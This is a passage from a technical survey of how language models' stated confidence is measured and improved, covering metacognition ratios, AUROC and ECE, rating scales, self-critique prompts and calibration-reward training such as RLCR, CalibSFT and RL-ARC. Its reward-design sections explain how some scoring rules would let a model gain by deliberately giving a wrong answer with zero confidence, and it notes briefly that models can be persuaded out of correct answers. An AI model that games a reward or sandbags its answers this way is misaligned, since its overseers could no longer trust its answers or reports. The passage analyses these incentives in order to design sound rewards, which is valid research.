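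The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence reflected only part of the available evidence. AUROC mostly followed task skill, with a rank correlation of 0.9 with d' across the nine combinations of model and task. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks, but the ratios did not. AUROC alone would therefore suggest that both models were better at judging their own answers on some tasks than on others, although the difference came mainly from how good they were at the tasks themselves.

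In one comparison, Mistral on speech and writing had a higher ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on positive and negative sentences. The two measures mostly agreed when models did the same task, so AUROC is a reasonable choice for comparing models of similar skill on one set of questions.

The ratio assumes that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width and that the answer and the confidence rating draw on the same evidence. It also becomes unstable when d' is close to zero, because a small error in the denominator then changes the result a lot. *Measuring metacognitive performance*, a study of these measures in people, found that the ratio still depended somewhat on task performance and had poor test-retest reliability, meaning that the same people could get quite different ratios on different occasions.

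In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) examined 17 measures using data from human volunteers. All of them fell, as they should, when Rahnev corrupted a few percent of the confidence ratings. But many depended strongly on task performance, most had poor test-retest reliability, and none had every property a researcher would want. Servajean and Servajean note that Rahnev still considers the ratio a good default. Rahnev's data all came from tasks with two possible answers, because most of the measures apply only to such tasks.

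### The withdrawn ratios

Most questions people ask a language model have more than two possible answers. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) tried to extend the ratio to open-ended factual questions. The study used four small models that anyone can download: Mistral-7B, Google's Gemma-2-9B, and two versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B, one trained as an assistant and one not. Each model answered 8,000 questions at seven levels of randomness, for 224,000 answers in total. The study measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

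The table gives results on the trivia questions. The ratios come from the first version of the study.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Ratio (since withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.427 | 0.855 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.428 | 0.839 | 1.048 |
| Llama-3-8B, assistant | 0.543 | 0.831 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.600 | 0.747 | 1.048 |

Mistral ranked first by AUROC and last by the ratio, while Gemma ranked last by AUROC and joint first by the ratio. Mistral's confidence was the more useful of the two, consistent with their AUROC ranking. When each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, accuracy rose by about 28 percentage points for Mistral and 17 for Gemma. The first version argued that the ratio led to the better choice of model. Gemma did get more of its selected questions right (77.4%, against 70.7% for Mistral), but it was far more accurate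 to begin with.

In July 2026 Cacioli withdrew the ratios because an open-ended question offers no two-way choice from which to calculate d'. The first version had treated right and wrong answers as the two categories to distinguish, with confidence as the evidence. Both d' and meta-d' therefore came from the same table of confidence against correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1. The remaining differences reflected whether confidence varied more among right answers or among wrong ones. Mistral's original results were a warning sign, since it had both the highest d' of the four models (1.597) and the lowest accuracy.

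Cacioli's replacement measure is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that disappears once the confidence is known:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

This measure divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. It works for any kind of question, but it ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC. It also doesn't correct for how hard the errors are to detect. A strong model's remaining mistakes may be near misses, which are harder to spot than a weak model's blunders, and correcting for that would again require a d' that is not available for open-ended questions. In this study, the least accurate model had the most informative confidence and the most accurate model had the least informative, but Cacioli warns that four models are weak evidence for a general pattern.

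An earlier experiment shows what can go wrong if developers act on such ratios. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, trained Llama-3-8B to improve its confidence on science questions, the subject where its ratio had been lowest. The training did not raise its meta-d' in science. Cacioli had measured the original ratios on a compressed copy of the model, whose weights were rounded to save memory, but tested the trained model at 16-bit precision. When the untrained model answered the same 3,000 questions in both formats, its ratio for arts and literature went from 0.606, the lowest of four subjects, to 1.542, the highest. Geography fell from 1.210 to 0.798. AUROC ranked the four subjects in the same order both times. These ratios have the same flaw as the withdrawn ones, and several of the d' values were also below 0.5, where the ratio is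 unstable.

### How the rating scale affects stated confidence

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked models for their confidence on 13 numerical scales. Some ran from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, others ran from 20, 40 or 60 to 100, and five had unusual limits, such as 0 to 73 or 3 to 38. The six main models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions covered general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions.

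On the usual scale of 0 to 100, the models used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini rated 68.4% of its answers at exactly 100, but only 79% of those answers were right. The preference for round numbers remained when the limits of the scale changed. GPT-5.2 chose multiples of five for 94.2% of its ratings on the usual scale and 76.8% on a scale from 0 to 73. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 8.6% and 21.2% of each model's ratings were clearly outside the range.

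Dai and Wang recommend a confidence scale of 0 to 20. Averaged over seven models, the ratio of meta-d' to d' was 0.82 on that scale, against 0.76 on 0 to 100 and 0.70 on 0 to 5. On a scale of 60 to 100, the ratio dropped sharply, for example from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2. Accuracy hardly changed across the scales they used to compare finer and coarser steps.

These ratios are weaker evidence than the clustering. The paper's formulas derive both d' and meta-d' from the confidence scores, so Cacioli's objection seems to apply. The calculation also rescales every rating to between 0 and 1, then applies a fixed cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95. A rating of 95 is above the lower cut-off on the usual scale, but on the scale from 60 to 100 it becomes 0.875, which is below it. A model that gave 95 on both scales could therefore get a different score on each.

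ECE also improved on the scale of 0 to 20, but the size of the improvement depends on how the calculation groups the ratings. For the general-knowledge questions, the table compares ten groups of equal width with ten groups containing equal numbers of answers.

| Model | Scale | ECE, equal width | ECE, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 to 100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 to 20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
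| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 to 100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 to 20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

Switching to a 0 to 20 scale lowers GPT-5.2's calibration error by 0.028 when the groups have equal width, but by only 0.003 when each group holds the same number of items. The same happens with Llama. Most of the apparent gain in calibration depends on the grouping.

### The same answers, opposite verdicts

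Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence is better than token probabilities, and part of the disagreement may come from where they measure the probabilities. Kim and Kang tested this on all 20 combinations of five open models and four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text in front of the answer when they calculated its token probability.

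Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probability's was 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question, and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. A researcher would therefore conclude that stated confidence was better than token probability at picking out right answers if they used the bare question, but worse if they used the original prompt. Kim and Kang also tried two intermediate prompts to see which part of the text mattered.

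| Text in front of the answer | AUROC of stated confidence minus AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|
| The question, then "Answer:" | +0.134 |
| The same, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply | +0.153 |
| An added instruction to give only a short guess | −0.019 |
| The original prompt, which asks for a guess and a probability | −0.055 |

Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess, which does not mention confidence. One plausible reason is that a model given only the question tends to answer in a full sentence, so it assigns a low probability to a one-word answer whether or not that answer is right.

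ECE was just as sensitive, but not in a consistent direction. Average token probability was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, but above it in all 20 after the original prompt. Token probability was usually better calibrated after the original prompt when the model got more than half the questions right, but never when it got fewer than half right. Conclusions based on ECE therefore depended partly on how hard the questions were.

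Changing from the bare question to the original prompt clearly reversed which signal looked better in 8 of the 20 combinations by ECE and in 8 by AUROC. The main models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the shift also appeared in models with up to 72 billion. Multiple-choice questions were less affected, and the signal with the better AUROC never changed on them. The study does not settle the dispute over Tian and colleagues' 2023 results, because those results relied on probabilities estimated from repeated samples.

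### What a report of confidence should include

Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for comparing stated confidence with token probability. Most of it applies to self-critique too, and the experiments on rating scales add to it. A reader needs to know:

- What the figure refers to: the answer, the critique or the chance that a revision will help.
- The full prompt that asked for confidence. For token probabilities, this includes all the text in front of the answer. Kim and Kang found that a calibration correction fitted under one prompt did not carry over to another.
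- The rating scale and how often the model used each value on it. If nearly all the ratings are 95 or 100, a threshold of 80 will stop almost nothing.
- The model's accuracy and the rule for grading answers. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer instead of a looser one, the gap in ECE between the two signals moved by 0.181 on average if they measured token probability after the bare question, but by only 0.005 after the original prompt.
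- A calibration measure, such as ECE, with its method of grouping, and a discrimination measure, such as AUROC, with margins of error for both. On two-choice tasks, d' and the ratio help to compare models of different skill.
- The exact wording and source of the answer, if the model is rating text that somebody else put in front of it. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the reference form raised stated confidence by 0.114 on average, although both forms were right.

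## Improving stated confidence by introspection and by training

Models often state confidence figures that are too high and bunched at a few values. A user can try to improve these figures by asking the model to examine its own reasoning before it gives a number, which takes only another prompt. A developer can instead train the model to state better-calibrated numbers. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, training worked better, although even the trained models were often badly calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question.

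### Asking a model to find faults in its reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning so that this working leads to right answers more often. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested whether such a model could use its working to correct its confidence, a procedure they call introspective uncertainty quantification.

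The model first answers a question and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers then open a new session with the same model, supply the question, the earlier working and the answer, and ask for a confidence in that answer. They do not ask for a new answer, because models tend to waver between answers when they are unsure, and the wavering would distract from the assessment. They tried three prompts for the second session:

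- A neutral prompt shows the earlier confidence and asks the model to think about the reasoning.
- A fault-finding prompt also shows the earlier confidence, but asks the model to identify the flaws in the reasoning.
- A third prompt asks for flaws in the same words and hides the earlier confidence.

In one example from the version published in 2026, the model was asked what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra. The right answer is 1969. The model estimated 1961 from Serra's birth year and early career, with 75% confidence. When asked for flaws in its reasoning, it said the reasoning relied on "inexact biographical guesses" and lowered its confidence to 20%.

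The researchers ran the procedure on three models from early 2025: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science), StrategyQA (yes/no questions that require several facts) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). The table shows how expected calibration error (ECE) changed from the first session to the second, averaged over the models.

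| Second prompt | GPQA | StrategyQA | SimpleQA | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | fell | fell | rose | rose slightly |
| Fault-finding | fell | fell | fell | fell |
| Fault-finding, earlier confidence hidden | fell | rose slightly | fell | fell |

These averages combine opposite results from different models. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, most on SimpleQA with the two fault-finding prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been the best calibrated model overall, became more overconfident. The share of its answers with a confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled, and its calibration worsened most on StrategyQA and SimpleQA. Mei and colleagues suggest that the cause may be details of Claude that Anthropic has not published.

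A model can lower its stated confidence without finding its mistake. On a chemistry question that asked for the products of two reactions, o3-mini chose an option in which both products were wrong, with 95% confidence. It repeated the 95% after the neutral prompt, and gave 75% and 80% after the two fault-finding prompts. None of its critiques identified either wrong product. The main fault listed in the critique that led to 75% was a lack of detail in the working. Claude chose a different wrong option with 90% confidence, and raised the figure to 95% after all three prompts.

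So a request for flaws may just make some models state lower confidence. That improves calibration wherever a model is overconfident, even if its confidence doesn't fall more on wrong answers than on correct ones. The results on StrategyQA fit this explanation. The models got far more of those questions right than on SimpleQA, so they had less overconfidence to remove, and the prompt that hid the earlier confidence slightly raised the calibration error. Mei and colleagues measured ECE and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any one confidence group, but not discrimination.

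Reflection can also do the opposite, improving discrimination but worsening calibration. Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation*, studied models that rate the quality of conversations. The model gives each possible rating a probability of being correct and answers with the most probable rating. In one version, the prompt makes the model assess each rating and reflect on possible errors in that assessment before stating the probability. On a private set of 314 conversations, reflection raised AUROC from 0.591 to 0.697, but also raised ECE from 0.169 to 0.301.

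A correction after the fact repaired most of the damage. It treats confidence in a neighbouring rating as less worrying than confidence in a distant one. If the model chose rating E and gave each rating i a confidence C(i), then

adjusted confidence = Σ [C(i) / (1 + |i − E|)] / Σ C(i)

Suppose a model picks a rating of 4 out of 5 with a confidence of 0.8 and gives the remaining 0.2 to one other rating. The adjusted confidence is 0.9 if the other rating is 5, and 0.85 if it is 1. With this correction, ECE fell to 0.175 and AUROC rose further, to 0.740. The models were old (Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral-7B), and the correction only works for answers on an ordered scale.

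### Longer reasoning

A user of a reasoning model can also let it think for longer. Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose much more. Presumably, extra thought can fix a faulty derivation but cannot recover a fact that the model never learned.

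The researchers also separately analyzed questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero in every confidence group, so ECE equals the model's average confidence. Extra reasoning raised that average by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude, even though their answers were still wrong.

*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that models tend to state higher confidence after shorter reasoning, which seems to conflict with the finding by Mei and colleagues. Both findings can be true, because a model may reason briefly when a question is easy, which would link short reasoning to high confidence across questions, whereas Mei and colleagues changed the effort on the same questions.

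Telling reasoning models to work step by step made little difference to their accuracy or calibration, probably because they do so anyway. Asking for five guesses, each with its own confidence, lowered the calibration error for o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, but worsened both calibration and accuracy for Claude.

### Repeated self-critique

In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) found an even clearer split between models. They asked four open models to reconsider a question, check their own reasoning for gaps, and then restate their answer and confidence. Each model did this five times, with all its earlier attempts in view. Llama's average confidence fell on every set of questions, while Qwen's rose. Confidence was steadier in the other two, small reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

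On average across the models, repeated critiques raised ECE and lowered AUROC on factual questions, but brought slight improvements on mathematics. Accuracy did not improve noticeably. If the direction of the change depends on the model, a developer cannot assume that a self-critique prompt tuned on one model will make another more cautious.

### Fine-tuning on written critiques of confidence

Zong and colleagues then trained models on critiques, a method they named CritiCal. They took 2,000 questions from the training portion of each question set and had the model answer each one and state its confidence. GPT-4o, acting as teacher, used the question, the model's response and a reference solution to write a short critique explaining whether the confidence was too high or too low, given how clear and correct the reasoning was. The researchers fine-tuned the model to produce that critique when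 given the question and its own answer and confidence.

One question is whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal. The reference answer is yes, but the model answered no with 50% confidence. GPT-4o's critique suggested lowering this to about 20%, because the conclusion was wrong and the model had expressed doubt.

The table compares a plain request for confidence, a single self-critique prompt and CritiCal training. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC. ComparisonQA contains multiple-choice questions about single facts, and MATH-Perturb contains competition problems that researchers altered to make them harder.

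| Model | Questions | Plain request | Self-critique prompt | CritiCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | ComparisonQA | 0.195 / 0.628 | 0.238 / 0.630 | 0.194 / 0.630 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | StrategyQA | 0.226 / 0.612 | 0.238 / 0.603 | 0.179 / 0.644 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH-Perturb | 0.609 / 0.571 | 0.610 / 0.578 | 0.588 / 0.593 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | ComparisonQA | 0.326 / 0.598 | 0.327 / 0.602 | 0.333 / 0.580 |
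| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | StrategyQA | 0.261 / 0.559 | 0.278 / 0.541 | 0.176 / 0.630 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-Perturb | 0.480 / 0.274 | 0.516 / 0.271 | 0.432 / 0.328 |

The self-critique prompt raised ECE in all six rows, sometimes only slightly. CritiCal helped on the two datasets that require several steps of reasoning, but not on questions about single facts. Zong and colleagues argue that this is because a chain of reasoning gives a critique something to examine. The mathematics results were still poor after training, with the DeepSeek model's AUROC well below 0.5, which is worse than chance.

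Some of the improvement in ECE may come from better answers. On StrategyQA, the DeepSeek model's accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points and its ECE fell by 8.5. An overconfident model's ECE would fall by almost as much if it answered that many more questions correctly while stating the same confidence. The higher AUROC is better evidence that the model's judgement of its own answers improved.

Training on written critiques worked better than training on confidence numbers alone. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned models on data in which the stated confidence was replaced with 80% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones. ECE on StrategyQA was 0.193 for Qwen and 0.235 for the DeepSeek model, against 0.179 and 0.176 with CritiCal, which trains on critiques. The benefit of critiques also carried over to another subject. When Qwen was trained on StrategyQA and tested on MATH-Perturb,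 its ECE was 0.571, lower than after training on mathematics itself.

The teacher did not need to be well calibrated itself. GPT-4o's ECE on MATH-Perturb was 0.526, worse than the DeepSeek model's before any training. It could still write useful critiques, presumably because it was given the reference solution. The method therefore needs questions with known answers.

### A reward for honest confidence

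When developers train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a wrong guess costs no more than admitting ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that the stated confidence matters too. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c the confidence the model states,

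reward = Y − (c − Y)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. If it states a confidence of 0.7, its reward is 0.91 when right and −0.49 when wrong, an average of 0.49. If it states 1.0, its reward is 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.40. Understating confidence also lowers the average reward, to 0.45 if the model states 0.5.

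The same holds for any probability. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (c − p)²

The second part is smallest when c equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Its reward is then p², which grows with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties. Without the reward for being right, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

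This works only if the penalty is bounded. The Brier penalty can never exceed the one point given for a right answer. The logarithmic score, a common alternative, penalises a right answer by −ln(c) and a wrong one by −ln(1 − c), so its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. Like the Brier score, it rewards honest confidence in any given answer, but it can also make a deliberately wrong answer the better choice. Suppose the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.5, it gains half a point on average for correctness and loses 0.69 to the penalty, for a total of −0.19. If it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong, with a confidence of zero, it scores exactly 0.

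With one point for a right answer, this incentive exists whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for correctness shrinks that range but never eliminates it, because the logarithmic penalty outweighs the gain when an answer is unlikely enough. If the penalty is bounded, a large enough reward removes the incentive.

### What the reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and finally its confidence in the answer.

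The table compares RLCR with the same model before training, with training on correctness alone, and with a second model trained separately to predict whether the first one is right. The last three columns are averages over six sets of questions outside the training domain, including trivia, science and mathematics.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC | ECE |
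|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to judge it | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model's confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and its ECE on unfamiliar questions rose. RLCR reached nearly the same accuracy on HotpotQA, so better answers can't explain its much lower ECE there. Outside the training domain, RLCR's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as within it, but its ECE was still large, at 0.21.

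Training on mathematics gave a weaker result. Compared with ordinary training, RLCR cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. The separate judge matched RLCR's ECE on mathematics and had a higher AUROC there (0.78 against 0.67), but it did worse on other subjects. Briefly fine-tuning the model on example analyses before reinforcement learning improved calibration further, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% with RLCR alone to 43.8%.

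The model's stated confidences were still inconsistent on unfamiliar questions. If only one answer can be right, the confidences a model gives to different answers across runs should add up to no more than 1. The sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA. On other questions they often exceeded 1, though by less than after ordinary training.

Damani and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward from the effect of asking the model to analyse its uncertainty, and found that the reward had the larger effect. On HotpotQA, adding the analysis prompt to the ordinarily trained model lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it. On the six other sets, the prompt alone lowered ECE from 0.46 to 0.39, while the reward alone lowered it to 0.26.

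One possible reason is that a model may have information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple linear measurements of a model's internal activity can recover a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy, but that stated confidence varies along a different direction, almost at right angles to the one for accuracy. Prompting the model to think more does not necessarily connect the two. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) likewise concludes that calibration training sharpens a signal the model already has, and finds that most errors remaining after training have low confidence. Both results fit Lin and colleagues' tentative view that training GPT-3 mainly taught it to report something it already represented.

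### Why the numbers stay bunched

The proof about honest confidence describes the best a model can do under the RLCR reward, but training may stop well short of that. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, traces the shortfall to the confidence values a model uses before reinforcement learning begins. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B each gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and their confidence in wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as their confidence in correct ones.

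Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC. The model still stated only a handful of different confidence values. Its average confidence matched its overall accuracy more closely but barely changed with problem difficulty. From an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, accuracy dropped by 39.1% and mean confidence by only 9.7%.

The explanation lies in how reinforcement learning works. The model learns only from responses it actually produces, so a confidence value it almost never writes gets almost no chance to earn a reward. In a simplified version of the training, let π(i) be the probability that the model states value i, u(i) the average reward for stating it, and J the average reward over all values. The push toward value i is then

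π(i) × (u(i) − J)

Suppose a model is right half the time on some type of question and can state only 0.95 or 0.5 as its confidence. The average Brier penalty is 0.4525 for stating 0.95 and 0.25 for stating 0.5, so 0.5 is the better choice. If the model currently states 0.5 only 2% of the time, training's push toward it is about 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be about 0.051, nearly thirteen times as strong. Training therefore corrects overconfidence more slowly when the model almost always states the higher value.

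The researchers' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning starts. It has four steps:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and the researchers record the share of right answers.
2. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between that share and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, a right response gets 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, which matches the model's success rate.
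3. The researchers draw equal numbers of responses for each target value, because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1 and would otherwise dominate.
4. The model learns the target confidence from all the selected responses, but learns the reasoning and answers only from the right ones, so that it does not copy its own mistakes.

Reinforcement learning with RLCR or a similar reward then follows as usual. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics, with averages over eight sets of mathematics questions and eight sets on other subjects.

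| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC | ECE, other subjects | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT alone greatly reduced ECE outside mathematics but made confidence worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. The reinforcement learning supplied that ability, and the combination did best on both measures. Adding CalibSFT before four other reward schemes also lowered ECE and raised AUROC each time. Accuracy changed little, rising slightly on average.

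The gain from CalibSFT appeared whether the model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 9, as a probability, or as "low", "medium" or "high". A finer scale is useful only if the model has learned to use all of it. Two-decimal probabilities gave the lowest ECE on mathematics, but the scale of 0 to 9 did slightly better on other subjects (0.167 against 0.182).

### Scoring confidence in the reasoning as well

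RLCR judges only the confidence in the final answer, so a model can earn full reward for a right answer that rests on faulty reasoning. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, published in October, have the model state two figures, one for its reasoning and one for its answer. With r as the confidence in the reasoning and c as the confidence in the answer, they start from the RLCR reward and subtract an extra penalty:

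- a × (c − r)² if the answer is right, where a is a fixed weight
- b × r² if the answer is wrong, where b is another fixed weight

The first penalty discourages high confidence in an answer whose reasoning the model doubts. The second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Nobody has to grade the reasoning during training, because whether the answer is correct determines which penalty applies.

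The extra terms weaken RLCR's guarantee of honesty. The penalty for wrong answers lowers r, and the penalty for right answers then lowers c as well. With both weights set to 1, a model that has a 70% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of about 0.58 in its answer, compared with 0.70 under RLCR alone. Smaller weights bring the optimal figure closer to 0.70. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so lowering their stated confidence can still improve calibration in practice.

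Lee and Lee trained on mathematics and tested on six sets of mathematics questions and six others.

| Model | Method | ECE, mathematics | AUROC | ECE, other subjects | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

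Accuracy was also slightly higher than with RLCR in every case. On other subjects, however, the older Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.54, which is close to chance. Its stated confidence had moved closer to its overall accuracy, but a confidence gate could hardly have separated its wrong answers from its right ones. Qwen3-8B did better in both respects.

Lee and Lee removed one penalty at a time from the Qwen2.5-7B version and found that the penalty for wrong answers produced the calibration gain. With only that penalty, ECE on the other subjects was 0.15, compared with 0.21 with only the penalty for right answers and 0.20 with neither. The penalty for wrong answers does not include the answer confidence, so its benefit must be indirect. Perhaps a model that learns to doubt its reasoning in writing also becomes more cautious about the answer.

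Lee and Lee also report that RL-ARC made the model's confidence in its reasoning better calibrated, and that the model's reasoning matched its answers more often. Those results are less certain than the others, because Lee and Lee used a language model to judge the reasoning, and they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

RL-ARC changes the reward, while CalibSFT changes the model's behavior before it receives any reward, so a developer could in principle use both. The CalibSFT experiments tested five reward schemes, but RL-ARC was not one of them.

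### Unfamiliar questions without an attacker

The main experiments on introspection, CritiCal, RLCR, CalibSFT and RL-ARC did not test inputs that an attacker had chosen to mislead the model. Some of the questions were deliberately hard, though. SimpleQA includes only questions that GPT-4 got wrong at least once, and MATH-Perturb contains problems altered to test how a model copes with difficulty.

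The RLCR reward trains a model to state confidence that matches its success rate on questions like those in training. If no training question comes with a convincing argument for a wrong answer, the reward never penalizes the model for being misled by one. Performance already drops between HotpotQA and ordinary questions on other subjects, which shows how much the result depends on the training material. With introspection, the second session includes the model's reasoning from the first, so an argument that misled the model once may reappear in the text it is supposed to check.

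Asking a model for its confidence may even make it easier to mislead. In persuasion experiments, *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that models gave up correct answers more readily when the prompt also asked them to state their confidence.

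## Confidence in the critique itself

Zong and colleagues used written critiques to correct a model's confidence in its answers. Other researchers have tested whether a model's confidence in its critique predicts whether the critique is right. Most of them studied models that critique another model's work, so their results apply only partly to self-critique.

### What counts as a right critique

A critique usually contains a verdict (the answer is right or wrong) and advice. Researchers can check the verdict against the true answer. There is no true answer to compare the advice with, so they usually check whether the next attempt succeeds.

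*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang et al., 2025) calls these two qualities discriminability and helpfulness, and finds that training for helpfulness does not produce discriminability. Its critic, a small Qwen model, commented on another model's answers to school mathematics problems. Rewarding the critic for right answers after revision made it too cautious. The other model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but corrected few additional wrong answers. When the reward was 1 point for a corrected answer and only 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right, the critic pushed for more changes, and the other model continued to change right answers to wrong ones. Under each reward, the critic's verdicts improved on one kind of answer, right or wrong, and got worse on the other. Rewarding correct verdicts first and adding the reward for successful revision later worked better. *Learning the Loop, Not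 Just the Page* (2026) reports a similar result for critics of generated web pages, where training on either quality alone did worse than training on both in stages.

A critique can also be poor even when its verdict is right. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people assess critiques from an earlier benchmark that had graded them only by their verdicts.

| Human assessment | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
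|---|---|---|
| High quality | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Low quality | 26.0% | 4.1% |

Critiques with a correct verdict were good less often than those with a wrong verdict (68% compared with 78%), so a correct verdict did not help identify good critiques.

Tang and colleagues prefer to score a critique by the correction that follows it. This score has its own weakness, since it depends on the reviser as well as the critic. It can be low after a good critique because the reviser could not use it, or high after a useless one because the reviser would have solved the problem anyway. A critic that writes its own correction can also solve the problem from scratch instead of assessing the given answer. Tang and colleagues tried to prevent this with their prompt and a later check.

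### Scoring the reasons

Some metrics score the content of the critique directly. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) splits a critique into single statements and computes its precision (the share of its statements that are factual) and recall (the share of a reference critique's points that it covers). *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) similarly scores critiques against human ones.

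In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to choose the better of two replies and list their reasons. Another model then matched these reasons one to one with those of human experts, so that a single vague reason could not count several times. Each model's score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of the experts' reasons that the model recovers.

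In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for something called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The experts preferred the second of two sets. They noted that the first set left out the name, used hashtags and broke the length limit, and that the second left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second set but made none of these four points. Instead, it praised the set's emojis, clear labels and heading, which gave the length as fewer than 100 characters. The larger o3 also chose the second set and made three of the four points. Over the whole test, the two models had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

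Even the best models scored only about 0.4. The score measures agreement with the experts, and a sound reason that the experts missed earns no credit, so this result doesn't mean that 60% of the models' reasons were wrong.

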